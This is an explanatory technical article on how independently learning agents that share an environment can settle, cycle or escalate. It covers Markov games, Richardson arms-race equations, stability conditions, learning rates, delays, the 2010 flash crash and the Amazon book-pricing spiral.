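# Stability and escalation when learning agents interfere with each other's environments

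## What it means for learning agents to interfere with each other

When several agents learn at the same time in one environment, each changes the conditions from which the others learn. Their joint behaviour may settle, cycle, become unpredictable or turn into growing mutual obstruction, and studying the agents one at a time will not show which. Game theorists have worked on versions of this problem since the early 1950s. It has recently become practical because companies now deploy AI agents in shared codebases and markets. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic called an increase in real-world interactions between agents imminent, and it has already studied a conflict among its own Claude agents.

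One agent interferes with another when its actions affect the other's rewards, the data the other learns from, the actions available to the other, or how their shared situation develops. The interfering agent need not be hostile or even know that the other exists.

### Two agents on one server

Suppose two software agents share a server. One copies files for backup, and its operator scores it on how much it copies. The other runs tests on new code, and a different operator scores it on how many tests it finishes. Every hour, each agent chooses to run either a few processes (a light load) or many (a heavy load). The processor has limited capacity, so a heavy load from either agent slows the other.

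Both agents use reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, which may involve chance ("heavy load with probability 0.7"). The learning rate is the size of the step the agent takes at each update. Exploration means deliberately trying actions that do not currently look best. Without it, the agent would never find out that an action it once rejected has become a good one. Each agent is an independent learner, meaning that it improves its own reward and treats the other agent as part of the environment.

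Let the hourly rewards be as follows, with the backup agent's first.

| | Tests: light | Tests: heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **Backup: light** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Backup: heavy** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent earns more with a heavy load, whatever the other does. If both run heavy loads, each gets 1, and an agent that switched back to a light load alone would get 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The only one in this table is for both agents to run heavy loads. Game theorists call this game the Prisoner's Dilemma.

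### The shared environment as a Markov game

The table treats every hour as a fresh start. A real server carries things over: files pile up on the disk and unfinished jobs wait in a queue. The standard model for this is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Several agents act in a shared state, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on all their actions. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, write the two-agent version as

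$$\langle S, A^1, A^2, r^1, r^2, p, \gamma \rangle .$$

$S$ is the set of states, such as every combination of queue length and free disk space. $A^1$ and $A^2$ are the two agents' sets of actions. The reward $r^i(s,a^1,a^2)$ goes to agent $i$ when the agents take actions $a^1$ and $a^2$ in state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s,a^1,a^2)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. Agent $i$ tries to maximise

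$$U^i(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r^i(s_k,a^1_k,a^2_k)\right],$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the policies. The other agent's policy sits inside each agent's own objective. A pair $(\pi^1_*,\pi^2_*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if $U^1(\pi^1_*,\pi^2_*) \ge U^1(\pi^1,\pi^2_*)$ for every alternative $\pi^1$, and likewise for agent 2.

With finitely many agents, states and actions, a Markov game of this kind always has at least one such equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. This does not guarantee that agents who start elsewhere will reach it. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a classroom game in which each student picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium everyone picks 0. But students average around 30 on the first try, so a student who works out the equilibrium and picks 0 loses. Over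 repeated rounds the picks drift down towards 0. People reach the equilibrium, if they reach it at all, by adapting to each other, so we also need a theory of how agents adapt.

### Why the single-agent guarantee fails

A lone reinforcement learner has good theory behind it. The best-known case is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimates $q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry:

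$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \beta\left(r + \gamma \max_{\tilde a} q(\tilde s,\tilde a) - q(s,a)\right).$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $\tilde s$ the state that followed, and $\beta$ the learning rate. The bracketed term is the gap between what the agent has just seen and what it expected. The table converges with probability 1 to the correct values if three conditions hold. The agent must update every entry infinitely often, which in practice means it must keep exploring. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The environment's rewards and transition probabilities must not change over time. The proof uses a contraction. Apart from random noise, which the shrinking learning rates average away, each round of corrections pulls the estimates towards a single correct table and shrinks the largest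 error by a factor of $\gamma$.

A second learner breaks the last condition. From agent 1's side, the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ at time $k$ is

$$p_k(s' \mid s,a^1)=\sum_{a^2}\pi^2_k(a^2 \mid s)\;p(s' \mid s,a^1,a^2),$$

and the same averaging applies to its reward. The server's own behaviour $p$ stays fixed, but $\pi^2_k$ changes whenever agent 2 learns, so agent 1 faces a different environment each time. This is non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds that an agent's expected return can change even if the agent freezes its own policy, because the others have updated theirs. The contraction still pulls agent 1's estimates towards a correct table, but the correct table keeps moving.

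This can get worse than in the load game, where a heavy load is the better choice at every moment. In a different conflict, the same server has two disks. The backup agent has to copy the tests' output, so it gains 1 when it works on the same disk as the tests and loses 1 otherwise. The test agent gains 1 when it has a disk to itself and loses 1 when it has to share. This is the game of Matching Pennies. If the test agent uses disk 1 with probability 0.9, the backup agent's expected reward for using disk 1 is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, so it learns to go there. The test agent then learns to leave. Once the test agent uses disk 1 with probability only 0.1, the backup agent's expected reward there is $-0.8$, but its table still holds $+0.8$.

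How long the stale entry lasts depends on the learning rate. If each reward equals its average, the estimate for disk 1 turns negative after seven visits at a constant rate of 0.1, and after 69 at 0.01. If the rate shrinks as one over the number of visits, which the convergence theorem allows, an agent that has already made a thousand visits needs about a thousand more, and the test agent may have moved back by then. A shrinking rate averages out noise in a fixed environment, but it also makes the agent slow to discard old evidence when the environment changes.

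Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. In work on users who share a radio network, *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that independent Q-learning violates the stationarity assumption yet converges in practice when all users receive the same reward, since each user then learns to favour actions that are good for everyone. An older example is fictitious play, a rule from 1951 in which each player assumes that its opponent draws from a fixed mix of actions, estimates that mix from past play and picks the best reply. The assumption is false when both players use the rule, but play still converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and in games of identical interest. Shapley found a game in which it does not converge. Ozdaglar and colleagues also present independent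 learners that provably end up near an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum Markov games without observing the opponent's actions. These agents update their estimates of each state's value much more slowly than their estimates of individual actions, so the action estimates have a nearly fixed target. The theory therefore gives guarantees for particular kinds of game and particular learning rules, but no general guarantee for mixed cases like the server, where the agents' interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

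### Two learners as one system

Since neither agent's environment holds still, it makes sense to study the pair as a single moving object. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with two coupled equations. Let $\theta^1_h$ and $\theta^2_h$ be the parameters that determine the agents' policies at learning update $h$, for instance the entries of a Q-table or the weights of a neural network. Then

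$$\theta^1_{h+1}=g^1(\theta^1_h,\mathbf{s}_h,\mathbf{a}^1_h),\qquad
\theta^2_{h+1}=g^2(\theta^2_h,\mathbf{s}_h,\mathbf{a}^2_h).$$

The functions $g^1$ and $g^2$ are the learning rules. $\mathbf{a}^i_h$ lists agent $i$'s own actions since the last update, and $\mathbf{s}_h$ is the trajectory of states over the same period. The state evolves according to $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)$.

Agent 2's parameters don't appear in agent 1's equation and affect agent 1 only through the shared trajectory, which both agents produce. In a game with a single state, such as the load table, they affect it through the reward instead. On the server, a small increase in the backup agent's tendency to choose heavy loads lengthens the queue. The test agent learns from the longer queue and changes its own load, which changes the queue again and affects the backup agent's next update. The disturbance dies away if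 the resulting change in the backup agent is smaller than the initial one, but not if it is larger.

Real learners are also noisy. Rudd-Jones and colleagues add a noise term $\nu_h$ to each equation to represent randomness in exploration, in the environment and in the sampling of data for each update. Older work in evolutionary game theory averages this noise out by treating strategies as shares of an infinite population. This simplifies the mathematics, but an individual training run can differ from the prediction.

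### Four channels of interference

The backup agent can affect the test agent in four ways. The most direct is through the reward. If the backup agent hogs the processor for an hour, the same tests finish late and earn less, even if the server is back to normal by the next hour. The backup agent can also change the state transitions. If it fills the disk, a test run that would have left the server ready for more work leaves it stalled instead. The test agent's rewards may then drop hours after the disk was filled, and it has no way of tracing the drop to its cause.

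Interference through data is harder to notice. Suppose the backup agent takes over the quiet hours of the night, so that the test agent runs only by day. Quiet nights are the same as before, but the test agent stops collecting experience of them and its estimates go out of date. Reinforcement learners generate their own training data by acting, and *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) points out that in a multi-agent system each agent's behaviour influences the data the others receive. The paper regards this as an opportunity, because other agents can supply new experience to a learner that would otherwise repeat itself, but the same influence can also narrow what a learner sees.

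The last route is for one agent to limit the actions available to another. The backup agent may lock a directory or take the last free process slot, so that the test agent cannot start a job. A Markov game can represent this by letting the set of actions depend on the state, so the restriction is formally a kind of state transition. It deserves separate attention because an agent cannot learn about an action it cannot take, and Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the agent keeps trying every action.

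### Where the joint learning can go

Game theorists traditionally study which equilibria a game has and whether they are desirable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) argues that this static view misses much of the risk from agents that adapt to one another. It treats the agents as a dynamical system, a set of variables that change over time according to fixed rules. The variables include the agents' actions and the state of the environment. If the agents learn, their policies are also variables, and quantities like the learning rate are parameters of the system.

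The simplest outcome for such a system is to settle at a fixed point, a joint state of the learners that further learning leaves unchanged. A fixed point is stable if the learners return to it after a small disturbance. When updates are noisy, the policies keep changing slightly, so settling means staying close to one point.

Learning agents may also cycle. On the two disks, the backup agent chases and the test agent flees, and neither has a reason to stop. A limit cycle is a closed loop of joint policies that learning approaches and then repeats. Hammond and colleagues note that Q-learning, which converges for one agent under modest conditions, can cycle when several agents with partly conflicting interests use it. A cycle isn't necessarily harmful, but it can undo a property that people rely on. Their example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest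 bid, so no bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to it. When automated bidders learn in such auctions, their bids can fail to converge to those true values, and the auction loses the truthful bidding it was designed to produce.

Chaos is bounded, non-repeating behaviour in which tiny initial differences grow until prediction fails, so two training runs that start almost identically end up very different. Theorists have found it in many models of learning in games, and in some of them it becomes typical as the number of agents rises. The evidence comes mostly from small abstract games with simple learning rules. As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems.

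In a feedback loop, part of a system's output returns as its input, and the loop may damp a change or amplify it. If it amplifies the change, the result is runaway growth, in which each agent's load rises because the other's did. On a real server, the loads rise until they reach the machine's capacity and then stay there. The agents' loads may therefore seem to grow explosively over an hour but, over a week, seem to have settled at the worst possible point.

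A small change in a setting can shift the system from any of these patterns to another, which Hammond and colleagues call a phase transition. An operator who slightly raises an exploration rate or adds one more agent may see no effect for a long time, then an abrupt change in the whole system's behaviour. They cite a result by Leonardos and Piliouras that changing the exploration setting can alter how many equilibria a game has and which of them are stable, with no upper limit on the loss in performance. A test at one setting is therefore weak evidence of how the system will behave at a neighbouring one.

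Their list also includes distributional shift, where an agent performs badly because the others now behave differently from those it trained with. This is more a way that joint motion hurts an agent that has stopped learning than a pattern of joint motion itself. A negotiating agent that met only a few bargaining styles in training may be badly overconfident when it meets a new one.

### The 2010 flash crash

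The standard real-world example of a runaway loop among automated agents is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, but they do not hold large positions for long and soon passed the contracts on. According to the regulators' report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they began to buy and resell contracts to each other in a "hot potato" effect. This raised the volume, and the selling program responded by selling more, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked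 May 'flash crash'* (2010) relates.

The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in about 13 minutes. The exchange's safeguard then halted trading for five seconds, prices steadied, and the contract rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined trading records that identify every account in the E-mini market over four days, and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but did contribute to it. These traders took the last contracts available at the best price just before it moved, which speeds up small price changes in a calm market and deepens the fall in a falling one. The later journal version reports that their pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. All the short-term intermediaries together never had net holdings of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

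The selling program followed a fixed rule too, so a runaway loop does not need learning agents. Inspecting either algorithm alone on an ordinary day would have revealed nothing alarming, because much depended on the combination. The program sold 9 contracts for every 100 traded, so its own sales could speed up its selling only if each contract it sold led to more than about eleven trades within the minute. This is not a full account of the crash, since ordinary trading volume and other sellers added to the pressure, but it shows why rapid resale mattered.

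### Escalation, arms races and bad places to settle

Escalation is a rise over time in the harm agents do each other through interference, with each agent's increase driven by the other's. An arms race is repeated counter-adaptation, in which each side responds to the other's last strategy with a new one. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters to anyone who has to measure or stop either.

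If the backup agent goes from four processes to six because the tests slowed it down, and the test agent responds by going from six to eight, they are escalating, though neither has learned a new strategy. The flash crash was similar, with selling and resale each driving more of the other while the rules stayed the same. On the two disks, the agents can instead keep learning new responses to each other without escalating. The test agent learns to switch disks halfway through a run, the backup agent learns to predict the switch, and the test agent learns to fake one. The stakes remain one point an hour throughout, and the damage does not grow.

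The two can also occur together, as they may in nature. Faster cheetahs put pressure on their prey to run faster, which in turn puts pressure on cheetahs, and each side may give up more and more for its speed. Engineers set up arms races on purpose. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that a beginner program trained directly against a grandmaster would never win, so it would never get a reward to learn from, whereas a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. They add that this approach has a limit in two-player zero-sum games, because as skill rises, the useful policies shrink to a small set that beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, and new strategies run out.

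Escalation may end with the agents at a stable fixed point, which can still be a poor outcome. Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained pairs of independent neural-network learners on a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same four rewards as the load table. With one common exploration method, the policies gathered mostly near mutual defection, which corresponds to two heavy loads. With another, runs ended at one of two fixed points. In Matching Pennies, the same kind of learners kept circling. On the server, two agents stuck on heavy loads earn 1 an hour each instead of the 3 they could both have. If one tries a light load for a while, it earns 0 and goes back to a heavy one. An operator who checked only whether the policies had stopped changing would miss this problem.

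## Modelling the interaction and testing whether a disturbance dies out

To predict whether two learning agents will settle, an operator must first decide what to track. The simplest choice is one number per agent, the total effort it puts into interference, such as the number of extra processes it runs on the shared server. The alternative is to track each agent's full policy, including every probability or network weight that learning can change.

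Each agent's total effort is easy to log, and testing whether the two totals are stable takes a few lines of algebra. But a total doesn't show what the effort consists of. In the Matching Pennies example, each agent always occupies exactly one of the two disks, so its effort stays constant while its policy keeps circling. A model of total effort would also miss an arms race in which each side keeps finding new tricks that take the same effort. Modelling the full policies captures both patterns, but a neural network may have billions of weights, and the stability test then requires knowing how each weight affects the learning of every other.

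The modeller's choice of total also matters. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reviews the long literature on arms races between countries, where "effort" has stood for military spending, numbers of warships and even hostility. The two sides' efforts need not be measured in the same unit, as when castle designers competed with the makers of siege engines. Statistical estimates of how strongly countries react to each other can change with the measure of spending used.

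### Richardson's equations

The standard model of total effort comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Two hostile countries have arms levels $x$ and $y$, which change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=ky-ax+g,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=lx-by+h.$$

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels rise. On the server, $x$ is the backup agent's effort and $y$ is the test agent's.

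The coefficients $k$ and $l$ measure reaction. If $k=0.5$, each unit of the test agent's effort adds half a unit to the speed at which the backup agent's effort rises. $a$ and $b$ measure restraint, which is how strongly the burden of an agent's existing effort holds back any further rise. Richardson called this fatigue. Smith points out that $a$ could equally stand for bureaucratic inertia, or for how quickly a country moves towards a level of arms it has chosen. The equation is the same in each case, so an estimate of $a$ means little without some knowledge of where the restraint comes from.

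The constants $g$ and $h$ are what Richardson called grievances, the push that remains when both efforts are zero. A backup agent that gains from extra processes even on a quiet server has a positive $g$. A negative $g$ represents goodwill, or a penalty that deters the first step.

### When a disturbance dies out

At a fixed point both speeds are zero, which gives

$$x^*=\frac{bg+kh}{ab-kl},\qquad y^*=\frac{ah+lg}{ab-kl}.$$

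Now push the efforts slightly away from this point and write $X=x-x^*$ and $Y=y-y^*$ for the deviations. The constants cancel, leaving

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=-aX+kY,\qquad \frac{dY}{dt}=lX-bY.$$

Grievances therefore affect where the fixed point lies but not whether it is stable. The solutions combine terms that grow or shrink as $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is a root of

$$\lambda^2+(a+b)\lambda+(ab-kl)=0.$$

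The two roots add up to $-(a+b)$ and multiply to $ab-kl$. When $k$ and $l$ are both positive, the roots are real. If $ab>kl$, they have the same sign and a negative sum, so both are negative and every disturbance dies out. If $ab<kl$, one root is positive and almost every disturbance grows.

This condition has a simpler reading. Suppose the backup agent's effort rises by one unit and stays there. The test agent's effort then settles $l/b$ higher. If the backup agent replies to that rise, its own effort goes up by a further $k/a$ times $l/b$. The change that returns to it is the loop gain,

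$$L=\frac{kl}{ab},$$

and $ab>kl$ is the same statement as $L<1$. A second trip round the loop returns $L^2$, a third $L^3$, and the total effect of the original unit is $1+L+L^2+\dots=1/(1-L)$. With $L=0.25$ this comes to 1.33 units. With $L=0.81$ it is 5.3, so a pair can be stable and still magnify every push several times over.

*Dynamics and Stability under Iterated Sanctions and Counter-sanctions* (Fradkov, 2022) derives the same rule for two sides that act in rounds. One side answers the other's latest increase in sanctions with an increase $\alpha$ times as large, the other side responds with one $\beta$ times as large, and the exchange dies down only if $\alpha\beta<1$. Either side can bring the product below 1 by reducing its own response, so an operator who controls only one of two agents may still be able to stabilise the pair.

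Fradkov shows that when the two responses vary randomly in strength, the average squared change shrinks only if $(\alpha^2+\sigma_x^2)(\beta^2+\sigma_y^2)<1$, where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the response strengths. If $\alpha=\beta=0.9$, which is stable without noise, and both standard deviations are 0.5, the product is about 1.12, so the average squared change does not shrink. Most runs would still die down, but a few would grow so large that they dominate the average.

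Disturbances grow when the loop gain is above 1, but the two efforts don't necessarily both rise. If each agent backs off when the other pushes, $k$ and $l$ are negative and their product is still positive. With $a=b=g=h=1$ and $k=l=-1.2$, the balanced fixed point is unstable because whichever agent gets slightly ahead drives the other's effort to 0, while its own settles at 1. If one agent chases while the other retreats, $kl$ is negative and the stability condition always holds, so the efforts spiral inwards as long as both agents have some restraint.

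Testing agents in pairs isn't enough when there are more than two. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair is stable. Suppose three agents each have a restraint of $a=1$ and react to each of the others with strength 0.6. Any two alone are stable because their loop gain is 0.36, which is below 1. With all three, each agent's combined reaction to the other two is 1.2, which exceeds its restraint, so their efforts grow without limit.

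### Learners that follow the equations

Richardson wrote about governments, but two very simple learning programs obey his equations exactly. Let the backup agent's payoff be

$$u_1=gx+kxy-\tfrac{a}{2}x^2-cy,$$

and let the test agent's be $u_2=hy+lxy-\tfrac{b}{2}y^2-cx$. The term $gx$ is what the backup agent gains from its own effort. The term $kxy$ makes that effort worth more when the other agent is also pushing, as an extra place in the queue is worth more when the queue is long. The squared term is the cost of the effort, and $-cy$ is the harm that the other agent does.

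Gradient ascent is the learning rule that moves a choice in whichever direction raises the payoff, at a speed proportional to the slope. The slope of $u_1$ as the backup agent varies $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x}=g+ky-ax,$$

which is the right-hand side of Richardson's first equation. The second follows in the same way.

Consider an example in which $a=b=g=h=1$, $c=3$ and efforts cannot fall below zero. With $k=l=0.5$, the loop gain is 0.25, and both agents settle at effort 2 from any starting point. Each then receives $2+2-2-6=-4$, whereas each would receive 0 if neither interfered.

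The agents do not stay at zero effort, because the slope there is 1. An agent that moves alone from effort 0 to effort 1 gains 0.5 and reduces the other agent's payoff by 3. Its learning ignores this harm because the harm term in each agent's payoff, $cy$, depends only on the other agent's choice and so drops out of the slope. Raising $c$ from 3 to 300 would change the final payoffs from $-4$ to $-598$ without changing the path of learning. A stable outcome can therefore be a bad one. Opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its actions change what the other learns, can make the agent account for the harm it causes.

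With $k=l=1.2$, the loop gain is 1.44 and the formula gives a fixed point of $-5$, which the agents cannot reach because effort cannot be negative. If both agents start at zero, each agent's effort follows $5(e^{0.2t}-1)$, reaching 8.6 after 5 units of time, 32 after 10 and 268 after 20.

| $k=l$ | Loop gain | Where effort settles | Time for a lasting disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.4 |
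| 0.9 | 0.81 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | grows without limit | never |

In the runaway case, both agents' payoffs turn positive once efforts pass about 2.9 and then keep rising, because the bonus $kxy$ grows with the square of effort while the harm grows only in proportion to it. If the harm were $3y+y^2$ instead, both agents would lose more and more, even though their efforts would follow exactly the same path. Finding out whether escalation harms the agents therefore requires measuring their payoffs as well as their efforts.

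The algebra extends to other learners, since any smooth learning rule is approximately linear close enough to a fixed point. The coefficients are then the slopes of each agent's learning with respect to each effort. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, work this out for two gradient learners that each choose one number. They arrange the four slopes in a table,

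$$J=\begin{bmatrix} J_{11} & J_{12}\\ J_{21} & J_{22}\end{bmatrix},$$

and the fixed point is stable in continuous time exactly when $J_{11}+J_{22}<0$ and $J_{11}J_{22}-J_{12}J_{21}>0$. In Richardson's model $J_{11}=-a$ and $J_{22}=-b$, so the first inequality always holds and the second is $ab>kl$.

Chasnov and colleagues stress that a stable point need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the backup agent's slopes are $J_{11}=1$ and $J_{12}=-3$, and the test agent's are $J_{21}=3$ and $J_{22}=-2$. Then $J_{11}+J_{22}=-1$ and $J_{11}J_{22}-J_{12}J_{21}=7$, so learning returns to the point after a small push. Yet the backup agent is at a minimum of its own payoff curve and would gain by moving either way if the test agent stayed put. It remains there because the test agent's reaction to each small move pushes it back. Conversely, the balanced point in the example with $k=l=-1.2$ is a Nash equilibrium,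 but learning moves away from it. With Richardson's positive $a$ and $b$, every fixed point at positive efforts is a Nash equilibrium, so the only mismatch possible there is a Nash equilibrium that is unstable under learning.

### Step size and delay

Software learns in separate updates. With learning rate $\eta$, the backup agent's rule becomes

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\eta\,(g+ky_n-ax_n),$$

and each update multiplies the two components of a disturbance by $1+\eta\lambda$, one for each root $\lambda$. Both factors must lie between $-1$ and 1. For $k=l=0.5$ the roots are $-0.5$ and $-1.5$, and $1-1.5\eta$ stays above $-1$ only if $\eta<4/3$.

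The root $-1.5$ governs the difference between the two efforts. At a learning rate of 1.4, any difference changes sign and grows by 10 per cent at every update until one effort hits zero. From then on, one effort is about 4.7 and the other is 0, and the agents swap places at each update. They average about $-10$ each instead of $-4$. Two agents that start at exactly the same effort converge to 2 even at this learning rate, because there is no difference to grow, so a test that starts both agents at the same effort would miss the problem.

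Smaller steps help only if the underlying continuous motion is stable. For $k=l=1.2$ one factor is $1+0.2\eta$, which exceeds 1 at every positive learning rate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a corresponding condition for larger games, called diagonal strict concavity. Roughly, each agent's payoff must curve downwards in its own choices strongly enough to outweigh the effects the agents have on each other. Independent learners that follow their own gradients then converge to the unique equilibrium, and the usual advice to lower the learning rate applies. That advice can fail when the condition does not hold, and in some zero-sum games learners spiral outwards however small their steps.

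The two agents may also learn at different speeds. When each agent chooses a single number, Chasnov and colleagues find that a Nash equilibrium that is stable at one pair of learning rates is stable at all others, as long as the steps are small. In Richardson's equations, learning faster multiplies an agent's reaction and restraint by the same factor, so the loop gain does not change.

This reassurance disappears when an agent chooses more than one number. Let the backup agent control two quantities, its use of the processor and its use of the disk, with deviations $X_1$ and $X_2$ from the fixed point. The test agent controls one, with deviation $Y$, and learns $s$ times as fast:

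$$\dot X_1=-X_1+Y,\qquad \dot X_2=-10X_2+5Y,\qquad \dot Y=s\,(-X_1+3X_2-Y).$$

The dots stand for rates of change. Each agent would settle if the other held still, and the fixed point is a Nash equilibrium for every value of $s$. The pair is stable when both agents learn at the same speed. Once the test agent learns about three times as fast as the backup agent, disturbances turn into growing oscillations. A companion paper with the same main title, *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020), covers multidimensional choices and gives guarantees against this loss of stability for zero-sum games and for potential games, in which the agents implicitly cooperate. Outside those classes, an operator who has tested two full policies at one pair of learning rates should test again after changing either rate.

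Delay is a further source of trouble. An agent that updates from an old batch of experience responds to past values of both efforts, its own included. W. W. Hill put a delay $\tau$ of this kind into Richardson's equations in 1978, replacing $x(t)$ and $y(t)$ on the right-hand sides with $x(t-\tau)$ and $y(t-\tau)$. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, prove that when $ab>kl$ the fixed point is stable if and only if the delay is below

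$$\tau_c=\frac{\pi}{4(ab-kl)}\left[(a+b)-\sqrt{(a+b)^2-4(ab-kl)}\right].$$

For the example with $k=l=0.5$, this limit is $\pi/3$, or about 1.05 units of time. Hill's own threshold was three times as large as it should be, which gives 3.14 here. A modeller who relied on it would have judged a delay of 2 safe, even though the efforts would swing more and more widely.

Once the delay passes the threshold, lengthening it further never restores stability. Faria and Martynyuk show that behaviour near the threshold depends on the nonlinear terms, which the basic equations leave out. Depending on these terms, either the efforts settle into a regular cycle just past the threshold, or a large enough shock can cause runaway growth even just below it.

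The danger comes from each agent's delay in observing its own effort. If an agent sees its own effort immediately and only its rival's effort late, its restraint still acts on time. The delay then postpones the change that returns through the loop without making it larger, and in Richardson's linear equations no such delay can destabilise a pair whose loop gain is below 1. Fresh data about an agent's own load therefore helps stability more than fresh data about the other agent's load.

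### The two booksellers

In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were setting their prices from each other's, with a loop gain above 1. The biologist Michael Eisen found new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, on sale for more than a million dollars, and watched the prices for a week. By his account, which Gizmodo reprinted, a seller called profnath set its price once a day to 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

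The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and they doubled about every three days. At that pace, a price of $100 would take 52 days to reach the peak. The Register (2011) put the peak at $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 for shipping. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) dates it to 18 April and reports that the climb ended when profnath noticed.

As in the flash crash, each rule looks harmless on its own. Against a competitor with a fixed price, profnath would have been slightly cheaper and bordeebook 27 per cent more expensive, and both prices would have stayed constant. Neither rule had an upper limit or a term like Richardson's restraint, which would have pulled the price down harder as it rose. Either seller could have stopped the growth alone by lowering its multiplier, bordeebook to below 1.0017 or profnath to below 0.787.

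The programs followed fixed rules and did not learn. The case is good evidence that automated agents can run with a loop gain above 1 for weeks before a person steps in. It does not show whether learning would have led the sellers into such a loop or out of it, though a learner rewarded for sales might have found that a textbook does not sell at a million dollars.

### When the starting point decides

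In some systems, whether interference settles or grows without limit depends on the starting point as well as the coefficients. This happens in Richardson's equations when the loop gain is above 1 and the grievances are negative. Suppose $k=l=1.2$ and $a=b=1$ again, but $g=h=-1$, so that neither agent would begin interfering on a quiet server. The fixed point is at effort 5 for each agent. If both start at 4, their efforts fall to zero, but if both start at 6, their efforts grow without limit.

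A fixed point like this is a saddle. It attracts the system from some directions and repels it in others, and a dividing line runs through it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, find the same structure in a model of a race between cyberattackers and defenders that both use AI agents. The attacker has a capability $A$. The defender has a stock of prevention $P$, such as credentials it has revoked and dangerous tools it has removed. They change according to

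$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A\left(\mu e^{-\theta P}-\delta\right),\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=p-\xi A.$$

Without prevention, the attacker's capability grows at a net rate of $\mu - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the rate of decay. Prevention slows the growth by leaving less to exploit, and $\theta$ sets the strength of this effect. The defender adds prevention at a constant rate $p$, while each unit of the attacker's capability opens new weak points at rate $\xi$.

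With the values that Nagaraj and Lee use for illustration ($\mu=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$, $\theta=1$, $p=0.3$, $\xi=0.5$), the saddle lies at $A=0.6$ and $P=1.61$. Above the dividing line, prevention builds up faster than the attacker can erode it and capability decays towards zero, while below it prevention runs out and capability grows without limit. According to the equations, an attacker that starts at capability 0.3 is contained if prevention starts above about 0.70. This threshold rises to 1.61 at capability 0.6 and about 2.76 at capability 1. Two systems with identical rules therefore end in opposite states if one starts just above the line and the other just below it.

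In such a system an early delay can be decisive, because a defender that starts late begins from a worse position and may already be across the line. This is a property of the model and not evidence about real cyber conflict, since Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers to illustrate the structure and did not estimate them from data. They also hold both sides' behaviour constant, so the defender keeps adding prevention at the same rate however badly it is losing. The model still gives a reason for caution when testing other systems, because one training run that settles shows only that its own starting point was on the safe side of the line.

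### The objection that the model leaves out strategy

Richardson conceded that the countries in his model do not plan, describing the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Fearon (2011) objects in *Arming and Arms Races* that states in such models react automatically and never choose how much to arm or whether to attack.

In his alternative, two states decide in each period whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least $m$ times as many arms as the defender. In the equilibrium he studies, unless two equal states prefer to fight at once, they build arms until neither could win by getting one unit ahead. Each then has the smallest whole number of units greater than $1/(m-1)$. Each state stops at one unit if an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, at three if it needs 1.5 to one, and at eleven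 if it needs 1.1 to one.

The arms race in Fearon's model ends because both states can see that building one more unit would gain them nothing. Richardson's model can't represent this reason for stopping, because only restraint slows a country down in it. A modeller who fitted Richardson's equations to the early periods, when both states build every time, could therefore forecast runaway growth when the race is about to stop.

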